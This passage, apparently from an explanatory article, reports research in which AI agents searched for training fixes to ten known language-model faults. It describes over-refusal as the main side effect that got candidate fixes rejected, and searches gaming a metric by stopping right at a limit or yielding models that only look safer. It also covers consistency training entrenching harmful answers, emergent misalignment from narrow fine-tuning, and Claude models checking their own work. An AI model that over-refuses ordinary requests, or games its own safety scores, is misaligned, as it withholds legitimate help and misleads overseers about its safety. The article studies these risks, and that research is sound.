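A search that measures only one fault can't show whether the fix has made another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and scored every attempt on ten kinds of harmful behaviour. These only partly matched the original ten faults, and included encouraging self-harm and spreading misinformation. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one behaviour, produced incoherent text, or made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests.

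Improving one behaviour seldom made another much worse. Of 340 attempts on the smaller of the two models, 116 improved all ten behaviours, and only two worsened any one behaviour enough to be rejected. Smaller losses were common, though, and 135 attempts made the model somewhat more willing to help with harmful tasks.

The main conflict was between safety and usefulness. Of the 73 attempts that failed a check on the smaller model, 69 failed because the model refused too often. The best accepted method scored 21.6% overall, while the best rejected one scored 48.0%. On self-harm, for example, the accepted method closed 13.3% of the gap and the rejected one closed 57.8%. Without the limit on refusals, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

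A search that pushes against a limit also tends to stop right at it. The judge rated needless refusals from 1 to 10, and the accepted winner averaged 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the original model. The confidence intervals barely overlapped, so the method passed, although an ordinary test of the difference would have found a significant increase. The increase is small, equivalent to about two of the 548 test conversations going from the best rating to the worst.

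### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The experiment closest to commercial practice used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety-related training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The agent, a slightly less capable model called Claude Sonnet 5, had to reduce all ten faults together under similar limits on side effects, and could change only the training data. Chen and colleagues treated the faults together because, for example, a method might reduce one fault but reinforce others.

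In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

This suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can remove much of the measured misbehaviour even from a large model. But the agent chose the dataset for its score on this same audit, so 65% is probably too high. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure, but that figure compares only the amounts of data needed for similar scores on ten faults. Anthropic's full training also has to prepare the model for many situations that the audit does not cover.

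The researchers also did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company that applied such a fix early in training would have to measure the faults again at the end.

### Fixes that reinforce or spread a fault

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to a prompt with added pressure as it gives to the plain version. For example, a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked directly learns to give the same answer when the user insists on Sydney. Chen and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that this training can entrench misbehaviour the model already has.

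This may be because consistency training uses the model's own answer to the plain prompt as its target, whether or not that answer is good. If the model gives harmful advice to the plain prompt and safer advice to some variations, the training can teach it to give the harmful advice every time. The winning deception method also trained the model on its own answers, so it could reinforce any mistakes in them. The deception benchmarks would not count this as a failure, because they compare the model's answers under pressure with its own neutral answers.

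Narrow training can also create new faults. Betley and colleagues (2025) used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. This does not contradict the ten-fault study, where the training examples showed good behaviour, but it means that a few badly chosen examples in a patch could cause faults unrelated to the one being fixed.

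### Faults without a benchmark

All ten faults had public benchmarks before the search began. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have none, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anybody to measure. Without a benchmark, an agent has no score to improve, and a check for side effects can't detect the fault either. ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" was one such fault until somebody counted how often the word appeared.

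*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much safety research involves tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether good test results mean that a powerful model is safe to release. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people are least likely to notice. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in safety research they might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model.

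Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating related pieces of evidence as independent. This applies in part to the ten-fault study, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and conducted and judged the Petri audits. If these models all miss the same kind of fault, it could go undetected at every stage. The secret benchmarks reduce this risk, since other researchers designed most of them, but they cover only the faults those researchers thought of.
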